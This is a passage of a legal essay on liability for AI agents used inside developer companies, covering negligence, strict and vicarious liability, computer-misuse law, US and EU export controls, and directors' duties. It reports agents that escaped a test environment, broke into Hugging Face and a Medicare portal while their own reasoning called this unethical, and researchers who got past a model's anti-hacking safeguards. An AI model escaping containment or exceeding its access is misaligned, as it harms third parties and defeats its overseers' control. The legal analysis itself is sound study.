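No statute specifies how securely a developer must contain an internal agent, so a court would probably look at industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. AI developers' safety frameworks could provide some of that evidence.

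A company's own framework can show that it knew about a precaution and thought it practical. If the invented company had promised that an engineer would review every change the agent made, and the harmful change went through unreviewed, the claimant would quote the promise to the jury. Other companies' frameworks can show what is feasible even if the invented company promised much less.

Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. That reasoning is relevant to OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging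 Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A spokesperson complained that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Such wide recognition may show that the problem is hard to solve, but it also suggests that OpenAI could foresee it.

Breaking a safety statute can be stronger evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so breaching the framework also breaches the statute. The company would argue that SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and that a $5 million break-in is not the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had killed dozens of people.

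Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence claims could also discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate risks, or treat such investigations as evidence of care.

To avoid discouraging companies from fixing things, California's evidence rules prevent a claimant from using improvements a defendant made after an accident to prove that it had been negligent. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. The California rule would not stop someone suing the invented company from citing OpenAI's changes as proof that better containment was possible.

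### Causation and evidence

The claimant must also prove that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was a foreseeable result. When a released model causes harm, the developer can often blame a user. Courts may treat a third party's unforeseeable misuse as an "intervening cause" that ends the developer's liability. An internal agent has no outside users to blame. The company could blame an employee, but employers are usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work. It could also blame someone who stole the model, but it would then have to defend its security.

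It could also argue that the victim was partly at fault. According to LASST, the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, and the Medicare portal had a flaw that the agent exploited. California reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, so a company that lost $5 million and was 20% at fault would recover $4 million.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" clearly covers internal deployment. The defendant can still make other arguments about causation and foreseeability, such as that no reasonable developer would have expected the system's behaviour.

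A more practical obstacle for claimants is that the developer holds almost all the evidence. The Medicare agency learned of the June break-in 83 days later, and only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI had found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A small business might never discover that an AI agent had broken into its systems, or whose agent it was.

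American claimants can use pre-trial discovery to demand logs, emails and test results, but they must first learn enough to file a case, which is difficult. LASST based much of its complaint on OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, both published on 26 August. A developer that publishes a candid account of an incident therefore makes it easier for others to sue. Some may respond by publishing less, which is one reason the state laws require incident reports.

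A claimant with little evidence might also rely on the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who could not prove how it had happened. The court allowed the jury to infer negligence because the defendant controlled the warehouse and barrels don't normally fall out of windows when people are careful.

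An internal agent fits the second part of this reasoning well, since it runs on the developer's computers under the developer's instructions. The first part is harder to apply, because nobody has enough experience to know whether agents ever escape from a carefully run laboratory. If they do, an escape alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Damage and the economic loss rule

Negligence law mainly compensates people for injuries, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them. Under the economic loss rule, people who have lost only money usually can't recover it. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from an underground storage site forced thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims, partly because it saw no sensible way to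 decide which of the many people who had lost money should be able to sue.

| What the agent does | Can the victim recover in negligence? |
|---|---|
| Shuts down hospital equipment and injures a patient | Yes |
| Destroys a factory's machinery | Yes, including profits lost because of the damage |
| Deletes a company's files | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
| Copies files, leaving the company with a $5 million clean-up bill | Uncertain, and often no |
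| Takes a payment service offline, so that shops lose sales | Usually no for the shops |

The fourth row is the break-in from the invented case. The victim still has its files, and its loss consists of what it paid investigators and engineers. It could argue that the agent altered its servers and that it spent this money repairing them. It could also point out that the reason for the gas leak decision does not apply, since only one company was hacked and its loss is easy to identify.

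Data-breach cases give the victim some support. After hackers stole employees' personal data from a medical centre, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that the employees could sue the centre for purely financial losses because its duty of care did not come from a contract. But the employees already had a relationship with the centre, which required their data as a condition of their jobs. California courts also tend to look for a special relationship before allowing this kind of claim, and a stranger doesn't have one. The lack of a contract therefore helps the victim avoid the developer's terms of use but may make it harder to recover a financial loss.

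Real victims so far might have little to claim. Unless the Australian government can show damage to its systems, its loss is mostly the cost of investigating and fixing the portal.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who keeps a tiger or stores explosives in a town must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts call these abnormally dangerous activities. Unlike strict product liability, this form of strict liability doesn't require a sale. The main factors in deciding whether an activity qualifies, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, are how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is.

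They thought in 2024 that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify if, for example, systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Systems have since gained that ability. Few companies train such systems, and the potential harm is very large. They also note that courts usually refuse to apply this doctrine to the maker of a dangerous object after it has left the maker's control. An internal system is still under its developer's control, so the doctrine suits internal deployment better than products.

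The case against strict liability is still stronger, because courts rarely add to the list of dangerous activities. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. If Bonta is right that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a flawed test environment and poor oversight, a court could likewise leave OpenAI's case to negligence law.

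To prove negligence, claimants must show that reasonable precautions would have contained the agent, but the argument for strict liability is stronger if no reasonable precaution would have worked. Claimants can plead both, though proving one tends to weaken the other.

The result may also depend on how a court describes the activity. The invented company would prefer to call it using AI to write code, which is now common in software companies, while a claimant would call it running a frontier agent with few safeguards, wide permissions and a route to the internet, which is not common.

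Even a successful argument might not help the hacked company. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, this form of liability covers physical harm to people and tangible property, so it would exclude the cost of cleaning up copied files. It is also less useful in Australia, where the High Court absorbed a similar English rule into ordinary negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994).

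### Vicarious liability for an agent's acts

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the hacked company would not have to prove that anyone at the developer had been careless.

There is a reasonable argument for holding a company liable for harm done by its AI agent as it would be for harm done by an employee. Suppose the agent does work that engineers would otherwise do, on the company's instructions and for its profit. If an engineer damaged someone else's system while doing that work, the company would normally have to pay. It seems odd that the company could reduce its liability by replacing the engineer with an agent.

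But the rule applies only if the worker committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to decide how a reasonable AI agent behaves before it could call one negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents in the legal sense.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for its own negligence after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. The decision does not bind other courts and involved a customer, but an American judge would probably be just as unwilling to let a developer blame its software.

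*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A court could agree and still require proof that the company itself was at fault. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the company is responsible for using it carelessly, just as a driver is responsible for careless driving but not for every accident.

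An employer is still vicariously liable for the carelessness of its human employees in their work, so a claimant who can show that one engineer carelessly gave the agent too much access doesn't need to prove that senior managers were at fault. If that engineer works for an Irish subsidiary in Dublin, the claimant might have to sue the subsidiary for the engineer's carelessness and the American parent for its own mistakes in designing or supervising the agent.

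### Computer-misuse laws

Breaking into a computer is also a crime, and American computer-misuse laws let victims sue for some losses that negligence law does not cover. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim with at least $5,000 in losses over a year can claim the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring its systems. Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the law that LASST relies on, also lets the owner of a system recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. Either law could therefore cover most of the hacked company's $5 million.

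The mental element is difficult to establish. The main federal offences require that someone intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, and Section 502 covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. A company that honestly believed its agents were in a sealed test environment didn't intend them to enter Hugging Face's servers, and may not have known that they had.

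LASST has three possible answers:

1. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy. But OpenAI doesn't need that defence if LASST can't prove knowledge in the first place, and a rule that removes a defence does not supply missing proof.
2. The agents themselves seem to have known. LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The law can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but if software is only a tool, it is hard to see how its reasoning could count as the company's knowledge.
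3. OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. LASST could argue that a company that restarts tests after an escape knows what will happen next. This is the best of the three arguments, but knowing that agents might escape again is closer to recklessness than to knowing that they are inside Hugging Face.

The third argument could succeed on stronger facts. If the invented company's security team saw the agent inside another company's network and left it running to see what it would do, the company would know about the access from that moment. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has knowledge if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Poor monitoring alone would not meet that test.

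Australia is considering a way around the problem of intent. Its review recommended that the government look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. That offence depends on a person committing a crime, which an AI agent can't do, so an AI version would have to be based on what the agent did rather than what it intended.

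### Harms too large to compensate

Tort law can influence a company before anyone gets hurt, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

Suppose the invented company has $10 billion in assets and insurance, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its agent will cause $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If it considered only money, it would not spend $20 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

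Insurance could cover part of the gap, and insurers might insist on better safety, but companies may not be able to buy enough coverage. Anthropic warned investors in November that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The US Congress addressed a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which created a special system of liability and mandatory insurance.

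van der Merwe and colleagues describe other limits. Judges sometimes restrict liability that seems enormous or indeterminate. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most cases settle before a court has clarified the law. Developers also act on their own estimates of risk, so the company most willing to run a dangerous system may be the one that most underestimates the danger. They conclude that tort law should supplement regulation and can't replace it. That seems right for internal systems in particular, because the victims may never learn what happened, and in the worst cases there may be no company left to pay them.

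### Suing to prevent harm

On 12 November, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to act before a catastrophe by issuing an injunction, an order that would stop the companies from developing the most advanced AI models.

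The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. An unlawful practice must break some other law. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but it need not break another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the development of artificial general intelligence.

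Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, and companies do most of this work internally. The hypothetical company's agent is a modest example. A broad injunction could therefore stop an internal use that most product laws do not cover.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also argue that developers can't reliably control their systems and that the agents are already breaking the law. Statements like Amodei's make it difficult for the companies to call the risk imaginary, but an executive's prediction about the whole industry doesn't prove that a particular company's practice is illegal.

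The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has allowed private claimants to sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. LASST claims the same kind of loss in its own suit, saying its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about Hugging Face.

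The companies will probably also cite SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid conduct that the legislature has permitted. The companies could argue that California chose to regulate frontier development through published frameworks and incident reports, and so decided not to ban it. The plaintiffs could answer that SB 53 never declares such development lawful, and that *Cel-Tech* requires more than the legislature's silence. That is a good answer, but the plaintiffs would still need to prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair.

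The biggest obstacle to the requested injunction is its scope. A judge would have to decide which models are too advanced, supervise five companies' research and consider the benefits the public would lose, while competitors elsewhere carried on. California courts can refuse an injunction when a case would require them to make complex policy or act as a regulator, as this one probably would.

Bonta's suit has a better chance because a public prosecutor doesn't need to have lost money, and because he is challenging one company's safety practices and public statements instead of an entire field of research. His nuisance claim could also lead to an order to remove a danger before it causes more harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld such an order against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply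 that a break-in at a private platform doesn't interfere with a right shared by the whole community. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court used similar reasoning to reject a nuisance claim over the marketing of opioids.

The money at stake in Bonta's suit may be small. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted a violation for each person OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

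The day after the nonprofits filed their case, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled on any of the allegations, according to Bot Mutiny.

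## Checking export controls on access by staff and foreign offices

Export controls can apply to the invented company even though it has sold nothing and harmed nobody, because it employs foreign nationals in California and a team in Dublin. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. The EAR are meant largely to keep civilian technology with military uses away from hostile governments.

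### From item to licence

The regulations apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something else. The regulations cover almost anything made or located in the United States, whether or not it is for sale.

The export rules don't cover published information or fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* describes as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A developer that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download can rely on the exclusion for published information. The invented company has kept its agent to itself, which puts the agent outside most product law but also means the company can't use this exclusion from export law.

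The next step is to classify the item. BIS maintains a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Anything covered by the regulations but not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries such as Iran, to people or companies the government has restricted, or for banned purposes such as making weapons of mass destruction.

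The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". If the company copies the agent's weights from California to a server in Dublin, it has exported them to Ireland, even if it owns both servers and no one pays for the transfer. The regulations exempt data that stays encrypted from end to end, but the Dublin server would have to decrypt the weights to run the agent.

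### Deemed exports

A deemed export is one in which the foreign recipient is in the United States. Under section 734.13, it counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer from India who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens, US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt.

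A similar rule applies abroad. If the Dublin office releases American technology to a Brazilian colleague, the regulations generally treat this as a "deemed reexport" to Brazil.

An employer already has most of the facts it needs for this check. When it sponsors a foreign worker for any of several common visas, including the H-1B, it must certify on the petition whether it needs an export licence to release technology to that person. It can't avoid the issue by hiring only citizens, because federal law generally bars employers from preferring them to permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The deemed-export rule exempts largely the same groups.

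### Whether using a model releases it

A deemed export requires a "release". Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Giving a person a password that leads to a release needs the same authorisation as handing over the technology.

Most people who use an AI model type a request and receive an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. It cites BIS's explanation of its 2016 rules, under which potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also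 issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has read as leaving remote use of software outside export controls as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

The best argument on the other side is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, access to the model resembles a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that humans write, but the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should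 make access to a model one.

That reply is persuasive for customers, but staff may have access to more than a chat window. The same essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, which it says are probably technology. In the invented case, some engineers also read and correct the training code that the agent writes. Showing that source code to a foreign engineer is a release, whatever the agent's legal status.

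| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The company copies the weights to a server in Dublin | Yes, to Ireland |
| A Dublin engineer gives the agent tasks while the weights stay in California | Probably not |
| The agent's code goes to Dublin | Yes, because source code leaves the United States |
| A foreign engineer in California works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
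| A foreign engineer in California reads code the agent has written | Yes, as a deemed export |
| A foreign engineer in California gives the agent tasks but sees neither code nor weights | Probably not |

The agent could also release another company's technology. Suppose a chip supplier has given the company controlled design files that the agent can read. If a foreign engineer asks the agent a question and the answer repeats part of a file, the company may have made an unlicensed deemed export even though no one opened the file. The agent's permissions therefore matter as well as the engineer's.

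### The control on closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written only one control specifically for the weights of AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them.

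The bureau focused on weights because they are the part of a model that is hardest to replace. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, copy it in moments and pass it on. The developer can't get it back. The threshold excluded smaller models because their weights were already stored all over the world, and controlling them would have achieved little.

Under 4E091, exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presumptively approve applications for 18 partner countries, including Ireland, and refuse the rest. There were several ways around the requirement:

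- A licence exception let developers send weights to companies based in partner countries without applying, if the recipient took specified security measures.
- Closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model were exempt.
- Deemed exports to employees were exempt if the employer had its headquarters in the United States or a partner country.
- Use through an app or programming interface faced no new restrictions.

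The invented company's agent, at 3×10^26 operations, was clearly the type of model the rule was written for, but the rule would have changed little about how the company used it. The foreign staff in California would have been exempt, the Dublin team could have used the agent over the network, and the company could have copied the weights to Dublin if it secured them properly. BIS wanted to control where weights were stored and did not try to control which of a developer's own staff used them, or for what purpose.

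Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091.

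The November rule is mainly about chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Although BIS was concerned here entirely with remote use, it required a licence for exporting the chips, not for logging in to use them. This modestly supports the view that remote access is not in itself an export.

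### What applies to weights now

Now that 4E091 is gone, no entry on the control list specifically covers model weights. A model's weights are probably EAR99 unless another entry describes the model. Some entries cover software specially designed to create or deliver hacking tools. Those entries could cover a model built for that purpose, but they would not cover an agent built to write training code just because it can also hack.

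So the invented company ordinarily needs no licence for anything in the table. It still has to check that nobody with access is on a government restriction list, that nobody takes the weights to an embargoed country, and that it has no reason to suspect a banned use.

The repeal also reopens the question of how to classify weights. ECCN 4E091 treated them as technology, but a company could now argue that they are more like object code, since they are long strings of numbers that a computer uses and no human can read. If so, a foreign engineer in California could handle the weights without a deemed export. The argument is reasonable but risky to rely on, because BIS has already taken the opposite view once. Copying the weights to Dublin would be an export under either classification.

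### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can change the default position quickly by sending a company an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a given item. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. These letters are usually narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

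On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Three days after the release, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

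The letter required a licence before any export or deemed export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood this to include its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 Act, a criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

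Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

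### Whether the letter was lawful

Lawyers objected most to the idea that access is an export. Mayer Brown points out that the letter treated use of a model over the internet as a release, contrary to the three advisory opinions, which were still on the BIS website. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had this power. The bill is therefore useful evidence that BIS lacked the power, but it is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

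The government could defend the letter without relying on access alone. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology. Instructions for a cyberattack, for example, could be information needed to use controlled hacking tools, and an answer containing them plainly releases them to whoever asked. But the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone use. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

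The military-intelligence power was a poor fit for such a broad order. The power concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered a Canadian in Toronto and a Japanese employee in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

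In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required for an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be a good answer for section 744.22, which expressly provides for such letters, but it does not explain how Commerce could use its emerging-technology power without the process the statute requires.

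Some export lawyers were more sympathetic. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. On that view, officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that a release was taking place.

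On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. Legion could reply that Commerce has reserved the right to do the same thing again.

These objections apply more strongly to customers' use than to a developer's internal use. Rozenshtein observes that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A court could have struck down the letter as it applied to customers and still upheld it for staff who handled the weights. Staff who only used the models through an interface would have had the same arguments as customers.

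### How the controls ended

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, "or to Anthropic's foreign national employees" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic could give its foreign staff Mythos 5, the version it had considered too dangerous for the public, but still needed a licence to give them Fable 5, the version with added safeguards.

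The 26 June letter is also the clearest official sign that Commerce thought its licensing power covered use by a developer's own staff, since it would not otherwise have needed to exempt them. But Commerce's belief doesn't establish that it has this power.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic that he recorded in the withdrawal letter: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic announced further details:

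- It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.
- It would give the government access to frontier models before their release.
- It would share information about new ways around its safeguards quickly.
- It would set aside computing power for joint research with the government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). It restored access to Mythos 5 more gradually, starting with organisations in the United States, and said it would coordinate with the government before giving it to more partners (MLex, 2026).

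The withdrawal letter reserves the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to a hearing. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that in August five senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use in future and how a company could challenge a restriction. Kessler had already told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

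Most of these commitments concern released models. For example, the government gets early access before a release, so a model that Anthropic never plans to release might never be covered. The promise to address security risks could be read to include unreleased models, but the detailed terms are not public.

### Controls on access are not controls on safety

Export law determines who may receive a technology, but it does not require the technology to be safe for those people. Suppose Commerce sent the invented company a letter about its agent with the same terms as the one it sent Anthropic. The company could comply by suspending access for the Dublin team and the foreign nationals in California. Its American staff could still remove the agent's remaining safeguards, connect it to the internet and leave it running unsupervised all weekend without breaching the letter. A company whose staff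 were all Americans working in the United States would not have to change anything.

Complying would also be much easier than it was for Anthropic, because an employer knows its staff's nationalities and can close the affected employees' accounts. A letter like the one that forced a public model offline for everyone would only reduce the number of people using an internal model.

The company would still have to look for indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that foreign employees may use a controlled model through internal tools or agents that pass requests to it automatically. If a foreign engineer in California submits a change to the training code and an automated system sends it to the agent for checking, the engineer has used the agent without opening it. Finding all these routes could take longer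 than 90 minutes in a company that has built the agent into its daily work.

Losing foreign staff could make the agent less safe. If half the engineers who review its code are foreign nationals, then without them the other half must review twice as much or let more changes through unchecked.

Commerce used the June letter to obtain better safeguards as well as to restrict access, and BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. But this leverage depends on how much a company needs foreign users. It was strong against Anthropic because the company was losing access to its customers. The invented company would lose some of its engineers' productivity, but it might decide that it could manage without the Dublin team until the next model was finished. The government would also have to know that the agent existed, and California's law does not expressly allow the state to pass on its summaries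 of internal use.

Export controls encourage companies to prevent accidental exports, because civil penalties don't generally depend on intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could impose them under an earlier export statute without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. If an agent's weights required an export licence and the agent copied them to a server abroad, the company might therefore be liable even if nobody had told the agent to do so. This gives the company a reason to contain the agent, but only against exports. The controls wouldn't cover a destructive attack by the agent on a hospital in California, though they would treat a harmless copy of its weights in Canada as a violation.

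### How the European rules compare

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) also applies to the Dublin team. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so the Irish office can usually show controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Dublin without exporting it. Separate controls on technical assistance apply mainly to help with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Most listed items can also move freely between member states.

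Sending software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export, and so is making it available electronically to people outside the EU. If the Irish office stored the weights and let the California team download them, it would be exporting them to the United States. It would need a licence only if the weights were controlled, and the EU's control list, as updated in 2025, had no entry for model weights.

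National authorities can tell a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. They can do this for specified reasons, such as a link to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. It would be difficult to use that power to impose a worldwide ban on access by foreign staff.

Weights moved to Dublin would remain subject to the EAR as an American item. If the Irish office later sent a copy to a data centre in Singapore, the company would have to check both the EAR and the export rules that apply in Ireland.

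## Examining the duties of directors and the disclosures owed to investors

Directors owe duties to their company from the day they join its board, whether or not it ever releases a product. Corporate law therefore applies earlier than export controls, which apply when someone receives a technology. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about serious risks, including risks from tools that no customer has seen. These duties protect the company and its investors, so they protect other people from harm by an internal system only if they make the company more careful.

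Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, and we assume the invented company is too. SpaceX, which owns an AI business, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so its directors' duties come from Texas law.

### The oversight duty

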